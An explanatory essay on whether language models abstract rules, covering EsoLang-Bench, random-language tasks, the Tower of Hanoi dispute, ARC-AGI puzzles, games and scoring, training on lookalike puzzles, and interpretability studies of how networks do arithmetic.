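EsoLang-Bench, which compares Python with languages such as Shakespeare, found a larger gap than any of these. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. They then had to solve the same problems in five obscure languages, with the documentation in the prompt. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid, and Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks.

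The highest score in any of the five languages was 11.2 per cent, or 9 problems out of 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any language, and no model solved any problem in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 points.

The languages are rare, but their inventors also made them hard on purpose. The models scored perfectly in Python, so they could work out the algorithms, but writing an algorithm in Brainfuck is laborious for anyone. Some of the gap would therefore probably remain even if Brainfuck were as common as Python. A rare language with a simple design would be a fairer test. Sharma and Chopra mention an earlier study of languages derived from Python, in which examples in the prompt raised accuracy in one language from 16.7 to 30.8 per cent.

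The benchmark also lets models use tools and retry, as programmers do when they run and fix their code. When GPT-5.4 could see the output of its program and try up to five times, it solved 9 of the Befunge-98 problems, up from 2 with a single attempt. Sharma and Chopra attribute the improvement to the feedback, but in a separate test GPT-5.4 solved 7 with eight attempts and no feedback. Much of the improvement may come from having more attempts.

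Each response was also limited to 32,000 tokens. That is plenty for a program, but if the limit included the model's hidden reasoning, it could have cut some attempts short. For comparison, GPT-5 used an average of 17,000 tokens on one move in an unfamiliar chess position. The newest model tested was GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, so the results don't show how later models would do.

### Languages drawn at random

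Choosing tasks at random avoids most of the difficulty of judging what a model has seen. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) used tiny artificial languages with the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. Each language consists of the strings accepted by a simple machine with three internal states. For example, one machine treats *a* as 0, *b* as 1 and *c* as 2, and accepts a string if the total is divisible by 3. It accepts "abc" because 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

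In one task, the model received a string with a 1 or a 0 after each letter, showing whether the machine accepted the string up to that point. For example, "abc" could become "a1b0c1". The string had 30 letters, and the model had to predict the final digit. In the other task, the model received 30 accepted strings and had to complete a new one.

The researchers compared the models with a very crude program that finds earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and copies what came next. Looking at up to six symbols at a time, the program got 93.5 per cent right on the first task and 91.7 per cent on the second. GPT-5 got 83.6 and 77.9 per cent, and no language model beat the program on either task.

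When the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the string, GPT-5's score on the first task rose sharply to 96.7 per cent, about the same as a program that checks every possible machine (96.4). So GPT-5 could do the reasoning but needed to be told what kind of rule to look for. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models have learned particular languages and have no general theory of language. This seems too strong for GPT-5, because an unexplained row of letters and digits could follow many kinds of rule. The explanation helped less on the second task. GPT-5 reached 87.5 per cent with a version about a house whose rooms are connected by portals, but a more technical version left it with a lower score than no explanation did.

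### The Tower of Hanoi

A model can also fail at a very familiar task if it takes enough steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the nine on top of it. Each additional disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Seven disks take 127 moves and ten take 1,023.

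In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested reasoning models on this and three other puzzles. The models did well with few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference. The Apple team saw these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

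Alex Lawsen replied within days in a comment that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. He objected that the larger puzzles needed more output than the models could produce, and that some models had written that they were cutting the list of moves short. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people have to cross a river, has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but Apple had counted these cases as failures. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried did well. He later said that the comment had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

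The objection about the river puzzle was right. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only solvable versions, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. Output limits explain less of the Tower of Hanoi result, because some models were already failing at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves. In Dellibarda Varela's team's tests, the model also struggled at about that size even when it gave only a few moves at a time.

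The programs show that the models knew the method, but the models could have learned it from programming textbooks, where the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise. A variant with a new rule would better test whether they can work out a method themselves.

### Telling a slip from a missing rule

A collapse to zero looks like proof that a model lacks the rule, but ordinary slips can produce one too. If every move has the same chance of being wrong,

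chance of a perfect solution = (1 − chance of an error per move)^(number of moves)

A model that makes one error in a thousand moves would solve seven disks 88 per cent of the time, eight disks 77 per cent, nine disks 60 per cent, ten disks 36 per cent and twelve disks less than 2 per cent. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so these errors alone should roughly square the success rate. A model that falls from 88 per cent to almost zero with one more disk must be doing something else wrong, such as giving up or changing its method. The drop in the amount of reasoning near the collapse suggests that this happened in some of Apple's tests.

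Careless errors of this kind don't explain GPT-4's failures on the rare ciphers. Undoing a shift of 2 takes as many steps as undoing a shift of 3, so such errors would have lowered both scores about equally. When it answered immediately, GPT-4 seems to have relied on separate habits for a few common shifts rather than one procedure that worked for every shift.

Repeating a test also helps to tell slips from consistent errors, because slips vary from one attempt to the next. No model wrote a correct Whitespace program in eight attempts at each problem, but GPT-5.4 did write some correct Befunge-98 programs when given extra attempts. Sharma and Chopra found that most of GPT-5.4's Whitespace programs would not run, often because they contained visible characters, while its Befunge-98 programs more often ran and gave the wrong output. The prompt included the rules of Whitespace, so the model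 was failing to apply rules it had been given.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant showed that voting can correct a model's occasional slips, even over a very long task. They gave a small OpenAI model the method for the Tower of Hanoi and asked it for one move at a time, repeating each question until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. The model solved a 20-disk tower, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. Voting worked because the model was usually right about each move and its mistakes were scattered. It would not have helped GPT-4 with a shift of 2, where 98 per cent of the answers were wrong.

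## The ARC-AGI puzzles and games

GPT-4 was given the size of the shift in the rare ciphers it failed at, and only had to apply it. The ARC-AGI tests don't state the rule, and the main task is to find it from a few examples or moves. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, has since added a harder set of puzzles and a set of games.

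### A puzzle with coloured bars

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 has two to six example pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, a rule changes the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns. Language models usually receive them as digits, one for each of ten colours. The small puzzle below uses a rule from *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026). A zero is an empty square.

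```
Example 1                 Example 2                 Test
0 2 2 2 0    2 2 2 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    4 4 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0    1 1 0 0 0    0 0 4 4 0    3 3 3 3 0    0 0 6 6 6
0 0 0 1 1    0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0 0    0 3 3 3 3    0 0 0 0 0    0 1 1 0 0

0 0 0 0 0

0 0 0 0 2
```

In the first example, two bars slide to the left edge and stack with no gap between them. Several rules fit this. The bars might keep their order, or the longer one might always go on top. The stack might start where the top bar was, or always in the first row. In the second example, the shorter bar stays on top and the stack still starts in the first row, so the bars must keep their order and the stack must always start in the first row. The answer to the test therefore has 6 6 6 0 0 in its first row, 1 1 0 0 0 in its second, 2 0 0 0 0 in its third, and three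 empty rows below. The solver also has to see that the same rule applies to the test's three bars.

Case and Danger explain that no two puzzles in the test share a rule. The rules need only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and movement. A model can't look up the answer to a private puzzle, and a handful of examples is too few for ordinary training.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its designers removed the puzzles that a computer could solve by trying huge numbers of possible rules, and most of the new puzzles combine two or more rules. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people average about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 on one from the second.

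### A game with a bucket of paint

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning. Models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should try to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and colours don't have their conventional meanings, such as green for "go".

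One of the games, called cd82, has a container, some paint and a small picture in the top left corner. By trying the keys, a player can find that one turns the container and another dips it in the paint. The container's direction determines which side gets painted. The player then has to guess that the picture is the target, turn the container to match it, and dip. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

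Eleven people tried cd82 and eight finished all six levels, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who saw each game only once. Its frequent claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two people finished each one. On the 25 public games, its figures add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent, and the private games are harder. Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people "reliably score >90%", which is far too high for a typical person.

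### How moves become a score

The score depends on how many actions a model needs as well as on whether it finishes a level:

level score = (person's actions ÷ model's actions)², with a maximum of 1.15

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level, a model that also takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. Official runs stop at five times the number of actions a person needs, so a level finished in such a run scores at least 4 per cent.

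The formula in the foundation's technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132 per cent. The official scorer squares first and then applies the cap, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on software that shows models the games as images. ARC Prize's documentation also gives 1.15, or 115 per cent, as the maximum score for a level.

Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21. Suppose a person needs 10 actions for every level, and a model finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its score for the game is

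(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 21 = 8 per cent

A second cap limits the score for a game to the weighted share of levels completed. The model has finished half the levels, so its score would be capped at 6/21, or 29 per cent, however efficiently it played.

Because of the squaring, a model that took twice as many actions as a person to finish every level of every game would score only 25 per cent. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model solved few levels, and modest improvements in efficiency can raise the score steeply.

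The foundation changed the scoring once, on 14 April 2026. The human figure for each level had been the second-best player's number of actions, which luck could affect too much. It is now the upper median among first-time players who finished the level, which is the third-best result if four or five finished. The maximum score for a level also rose from 100 to 115 per cent, so that one weak level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. As of late November, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) listed no later scoring change.

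### Scores since 2020

The first contest took place in 2020, a year after Chollet published the puzzles. The table's contest results and the launch score for the games come from the foundation's technical report. The scores for GPT-3, GPT-4o and o3 come from Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024), and the GPT-5.2 score comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the GPT-6 Astra score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November figure comes from the Infobae column about Gary Marcus.

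| Test | Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 |
| | 2020 | Contest winner, a search through possible programs | about 20 |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 |
| | 2024 | Best contest score, with extra training on each puzzle's examples | 53.5 |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7 (87.5 with 172 times the computing power) |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Contest winner, NVARC | 24 |
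| | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9 |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 |
| ARC-AGI-3, official harness | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| | November 2026 | Best model | 81.2 |

In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, an entry has nine hours on one graphics processor with no internet connection (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026), while a company running a commercial model can use as much computing power as it likes. When a contest entry scores below a commercial model, the difference may be due more to hardware than to method.

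Entries for the 2026 contest closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize scheduled the results announcement for 4 December. A fourth version of ARC-AGI is planned. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation, but the foundation had released no official material about it when they wrote their paper.

### Tetris, Breakout and a lucky first level

In May 2026 the best models still scored below 2 per cent on the games. To find out why, the foundation went through 160 runs by GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18 per cent. For each public game, the team wrote a winning strategy and had AI programming assistants compare it with the model's reasoning. People then checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common errors.

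The most frequent error was failing to work out what a key was for after noticing what it did. In the game cd82, Opus knew by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined these actions to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Breakout. GPT-5.5 thought a game about matching combinations of keys was Breakout, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes it speculating that "the central object might be the ball". Once a model had settled on the wrong game, it wasted its moves testing rules that did not apply.

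Sometimes a model finished a level without understanding it. In a game called ka59, the player pushes shapes into matching outlines. Opus wrongly thought that clicking teleported its character, but the first level was so forgiving that Opus won anyway, in 37 actions. On the second level, it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities but couldn't commit to one. In a game about mirrored movement, it named the right idea, then moved on to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

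This is some of the best evidence for the view that models match patterns. The games need very little knowledge, so a model that fails at them probably lacks the ability to work out a rule and use it. But GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the official runs, so the foundation studied it in a separate mode that asked it to describe its thinking, and it may have played differently in that mode. There was also a problem with the harness.

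### The argument about memory

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

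OpenAI changed the settings to keep Sol's reasoning from move to move and to use compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. With both changes, Sol raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and wrote a sixth as much text.

Sol's official score of 7.8 per cent comes from the 55 games that the foundation keeps for testing commercial models, which are harder than the public games behind the 38.3 per cent. Comparing the two scores therefore exaggerates the effect of the settings, which roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2, but Opus got its score on the harder games. If the settings had raised Sol's score by the same factor there, it would have reached about 22 per cent, still behind Opus.

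Lost memory may also explain some of what the foundation saw in May. A model that loses its reasoning after each move is likely to keep reconsidering what kind of game it is playing, as GPT-5.5 did. Lost memory explains less well why Opus 4.7 held on to its wrong theories for far too long.

The foundation had a good reason for using plain software. When it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Much of the intelligence in that case was in the harness, and it was useful only for some games. Chollet would ban such software, but he accepts general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use, provided the company reports the settings and the cost.

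The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in September. With the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7 per cent at a cost of about $26,000. With a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction, it scored 99.9 per cent for about $19,000. Testing with the adapter cost less because Astra needed fewer moves. With the Standard harness, Astra cost more to run at medium reasoning effort than at maximum because it needed more moves.

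The lower figure is the right one for comparing Astra with models that used the same harness, but the higher figure is more informative about whether a model can find rules. People remember their thoughts between moves, and letting a model keep its reasoning gives it no information about the games. OpenAI also checked its explanation for the lower score by removing the obstacle it blamed and testing the same ability again.

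### Astra's notes

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. In July, Opus 5 had similarly translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections.

Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This result must come from the Provider Adapter runs, because a model that efficient would score well above 62.7 per cent. Using so few actions left little room for trial and error. A player who finishes a late level in fewer moves than most people probably knows what the moves will do.

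The May analysis found models that saw what a key did but could not form a rule. Four months later, a model was writing rules down and using them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot abstract. The model did not get these rules from the harness, which contained none about the games, so a sceptic's best remaining explanation is practice.

### Practice on similar puzzles

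Some models were trained on the earlier puzzles. OpenAI, for example, trained o3 on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, which the rules allowed. The foundation suspects that later models were trained on far more. Its technical report describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve new puzzles, train on the solutions that a program confirms, and repeat the process millions of times. The private puzzles would then be similar to ones used in training.

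The foundation believes that something like this happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. Part of its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, described the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt included neither the colours nor the name of the test.

A tiny model can also do well after enough training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a network with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each. This is about the same as o3's first score, although o3 was tested on a different set. The network scored only about 17 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A good score on the first version is therefore weak evidence of general reasoning, and the drop on the second suggests that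 the network had learned a narrow skill.

The foundation designed the games to make this kind of practice less useful. The private games use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. The designers considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

But the foundation's precautions can't stop a company from inventing similar games and training on them. Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format became public, and Anthropic has not explained the model's jump in score. Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on his games than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less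 familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on similar games, though his test can't show whether Anthropic did this.

His result fits the view that models generalise but do best near their training, though it comes from one person's benchmark and concerns Opus 5, not Astra. Before the big gains, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. The result is a reason to be careful with that claim. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the warning from Chollet's own foundation about training on lookalike games.

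The results would still be meaningful if a model had practised. A model that had played 10,000 invented games and could then work out the rules of a new one would have learned something general, much as Lake and Baroni's network did from its invented languages. It would be a less efficient learner than a person who can start playing without that practice, but it could still have abstracted the rules.

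### Larger grids

Nishat and colleagues, whose study supplied the puzzle with the bars, directly tested what models learn from practising on similar puzzles. They used programs that each generate an endless family of puzzles, all following one rule but with different colours, positions and sizes. They trained three small language models on 50 puzzles from each of 123 families. One version of the training used only small grids, up to 15 by 15, and another used only larger ones. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles from the same families that each model got exactly right.

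| Model | Trained on small, tested on small | Trained on small, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on large | Trained on large, tested on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 24.3 | 65.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 5.9 | 33.9 | 45.0 |

All three models did much worse on larger grids, even though the rules were the same. A person who can stack bars on a small grid can also stack them on a larger one.

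Part of the drop may come from isolated mistakes, because one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. A 20 by 20 grid has four times as many squares as a 10 by 10 grid. If every square had the same chance of error, a model that got 68.5 per cent of the smaller grids right would get 0.685⁴, or 22 per cent, of the larger ones right, which is close to Qwen3-1.7B's score. Its errors weren't spread that evenly, since in another test by the same team it did well on about 50 families and scored close to zero on many others. But the calculation shows that a model could apply the right rule and still fail on large grids.

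Writing a program avoids much of this, because a program for stacking bars is equally short for any grid size. In a separate comparison, Qwen1.5-MoE got 33.7 per cent right when it wrote out the grid and 59 per cent when it wrote a Python program. Nishat and colleagues did not report whether writing programs helps when the grid size changes, which would have been the most useful test.

The models did far worse on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. After training on the generated families, Qwen3-1.7B got 54.4 per cent right on new puzzles from those families and at most 3.5 per cent on the originals. The originals are also harder, so novelty explains only part of the difference. The models are also very small, and Nishat and colleagues say their results don't establish an absence of abstract reasoning. The study does show that a high score on practised families can reveal little about performance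 on unpractised ones.

### A solver whose rules anyone can read

AlexNot, the program by Case and Danger that solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid in a puzzle into its "after" grid. It starts with simple candidates, changes and combines them, and keeps those that describe the examples most compactly. Hints based on ideas such as objects and symmetry guide the search.

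AlexNot costs about $0.000035 in computing per puzzle, less than a five-thousandth of what NVARC's entry cost in the 2025 contest. When Case and Danger combined the two, they scored 31.5 per cent on the contest leaderboard, compared with NVARC's winning 24 per cent the year before. AlexNot evidently solves some puzzles that a neural network of that size misses. But it scores far below the 90 per cent that a large language model reached, and Case and Danger do not recommend giving up neural networks.

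Another advantage of AlexNot is that when it solves a puzzle, people can read the program and see which rule it used. A correct grid from a language model doesn't show which rule the model used.

### Right answers from another rule

The puzzle with the bars can be solved by a shortcut that doesn't use the concept of a bar. A solver could go through the grid row by row, skip every row of zeros, and write the remaining digits at the left edge. This gives the correct answer to both examples and the test. The shortcut and the intended rule would give different answers only on a different grid, such as one with two separate bars in the same row, where the intended rule would stack the bars and the shortcut would join them end to end.

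The shortcut is still a general rule. It fits all the examples, just as "copy the first nine digits and write 0" fitted every example in Marcus's training set. But a solver that uses the shortcut has not learned what the designer meant to test, and we can't tell this from its score.

Melanie Mitchell's group built ConceptARC in 2023 to deal with the problem. It sorts grid puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside", so a solver that has the concept should solve all the puzzles that share it. In a 2025 follow-up, the group asked reasoning models to produce each grid and state the rule they had used. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules often relied on surface features and captured the intended concept much less often than people's did. When the models received the grids as pictures, their accuracy dropped sharply,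 but many of the rules they stated were still right, and the models failed to apply them.

Accuracy alone would therefore have overstated how well the models abstract when puzzles are given as text, and understated it when they are given as pictures. The rule a model states is also imperfect evidence, because the model may describe one rule and use another to compute its answer.

The games are harder to win with a shortcut. Opus 4.7 passed the first level of ka59 with a wrong rule, but the rule failed on the second level, where the designers had added something it did not cover. With its reasoning preserved, Astra finished almost every level of the 55 private games it was tested on, including the last levels, which combine several mechanics and count most towards the score. Its rules may have differed from the ones the designers intended, but they kept working when the levels changed.

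## What the networks compute internally

A correct answer doesn't show which rule a network used, but researchers can sometimes find out by looking inside it. They record how strongly the network's units respond to many inputs and work out what each unit seems to track. Then they switch some units off, or change their values, and see whether the answers change. Without this last step, they might pick out a pattern that has no effect on the answers.

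### How a small network learned to add on a clock

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on artificial problems such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so ten o'clock plus four hours is two o'clock. The networks first memorised their training examples. Their scores on unseen examples later rose from chance to perfect, sometimes long afterwards. The team called this late change "grokking".

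Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. The network, a one-layer transformer, added pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping back to 0 after 112. It trained on a random 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen sums right too.

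The network had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them with two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so ten o'clock is 300 degrees and four hours is 120. The first formula gives 0.5 × (−0.5) − (−0.87) × 0.87, or about 0.5, and the second gives 0.87. The angle with that cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer C:

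score = cos(A + B) × cos C + sin(A + B) × sin C

This equals cos(A + B − C), which is highest when C points the same way as the sum. Two o'clock scores 1, three o'clock 0.87 and eight o'clock −1.

The network used five circles, on which counting from 0 to 113 takes 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 turns. This separates the right answer from its neighbours more clearly than one circle would. With all 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. If all five circles are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number about −2.

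The network's accuracy fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, but it performed slightly better when they removed all the others instead.

The researchers also measured how well the network would do using only the circles at each stage of training. This performance had been improving steadily long before the scores on unseen sums jumped. For a while the network contained both the memorised sums and the general method, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised sums as "noise". Training also shrank all the weights a little at each step, which gradually removed the memorised sums. The scores jumped only during this removal, after the network had learned the general method.

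Networks can generalise without the long delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated grokking on artificial problems like these and produced it with images, language and molecules. So grokking doesn't show that large language models suddenly acquire rules late in training.

The addition result shows that a network can form an exact rule from examples, without built-in symbols. But the rule covers only the 113 numbers the network was trained on, each of which appeared in dozens of sums. Each number has its own input unit, so a new number would have no trained position on the circles. Marcus raised the same objection in 1998 about his copying network.

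### Addition in language models

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else, and the results are messier. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing any steps. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough for each operation.

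Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made every number in that range a little more likely. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. Together the neurons can narrow down the answer, though none gives it alone. If some make answers between 150 and 180 more likely and others do the same for answers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 become the most likely answers. A neuron for a slightly different range could then raise 158 above the other two.

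Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

There are about 500,000 additions of whole numbers with a total of 1,000 or less, and the model handles them with some 3,200 neurons, so it is clearly not using a lookup table. It doesn't carry digits either, and it makes mistakes. The team found that the model had plenty of relevant neurons for the problems it got wrong, but their combined push towards the right answer was too weak.

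Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a method called circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the model step by step. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic has developed an AI 'brain scanner' to understand how LLMs work*, the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the total at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get the answer's last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

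The method gives the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5, although PC Gamer presents it as a reason why chatbots are terrible at simple mathematics. The estimate can be off by about 5 per cent for 36 + 59, but by less than 0.1 per cent for 4,345 + 2,678. A model that relied on these two paths alone would therefore add short numbers well and long ones badly, while carrying would work for both.

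*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the research company Goodfire, reports a more general mechanism for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The model places each number on several circles, much as Nanda's network did. A number's place on a circle with two positions shows whether it is odd or even, and its place on a circle with ten positions shows its last digit. The model adds on all the circles in parallel and combines the results.

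The same part of the model handles days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. When the researchers changed the values on the circles, the month in the answer changed too, but they had to use values many times larger than normal. They call their account "compelling, but incomplete".

Goodfire's account and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to even numbers looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but it could also be part of a circle with two positions, even and odd. Representing numbers on circles does not guarantee accurate arithmetic. A summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a related spiral code for numbers in three models. One of them, GPT-J, gets only 80.5 per cent of two-digit sums right.

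All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because the companies keep the models' parameters private. Newer models can write out a long sum digit by digit, which these experiments did not allow. Nikankin and colleagues add that their models receive each number up to at least several hundred as a single token, and that a model given separate digits might learn a different method.

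### The documents behind an answer

Researchers can also trace an answer back to the training data. They could measure a document's influence exactly by removing it, retraining the model and checking how much less likely the answer becomes, but this would take far too much computation. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues instead estimated the effect mathematically in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two of Cohere's models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

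The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 per cent of the larger model's. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents.

The training documents that mattered for mathematics questions often showed a method, such as a formula or computer code for calculating the slope of a line. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others with different numbers, whereas each factual question depended mostly on its own documents. Individual documents also mattered less for mathematics questions than for factual ones.

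This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models answer such questions by finding a stored solution. The estimates rest on many approximations, but the team checked them by removing influential documents from a smaller training set and retraining the model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

However, the study doesn't show how widely the models can apply these methods. The team chose tasks on which the models already scored at least 80 per cent, and a document's influence carried over only between questions of the same type. A model that learns from worked examples how to calculate slopes has generalised to new numbers, which is local generalisation in Chollet's sense.

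### Facts that work in one direction

Models can store a fact but fail to recall it when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When questions gave the description and asked for the name, the model got 96.7 per cent right. When they gave the name and asked for the description, it got 0.1 per cent right. After training on facts that put the name first, the model could not give the name from the description, and it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

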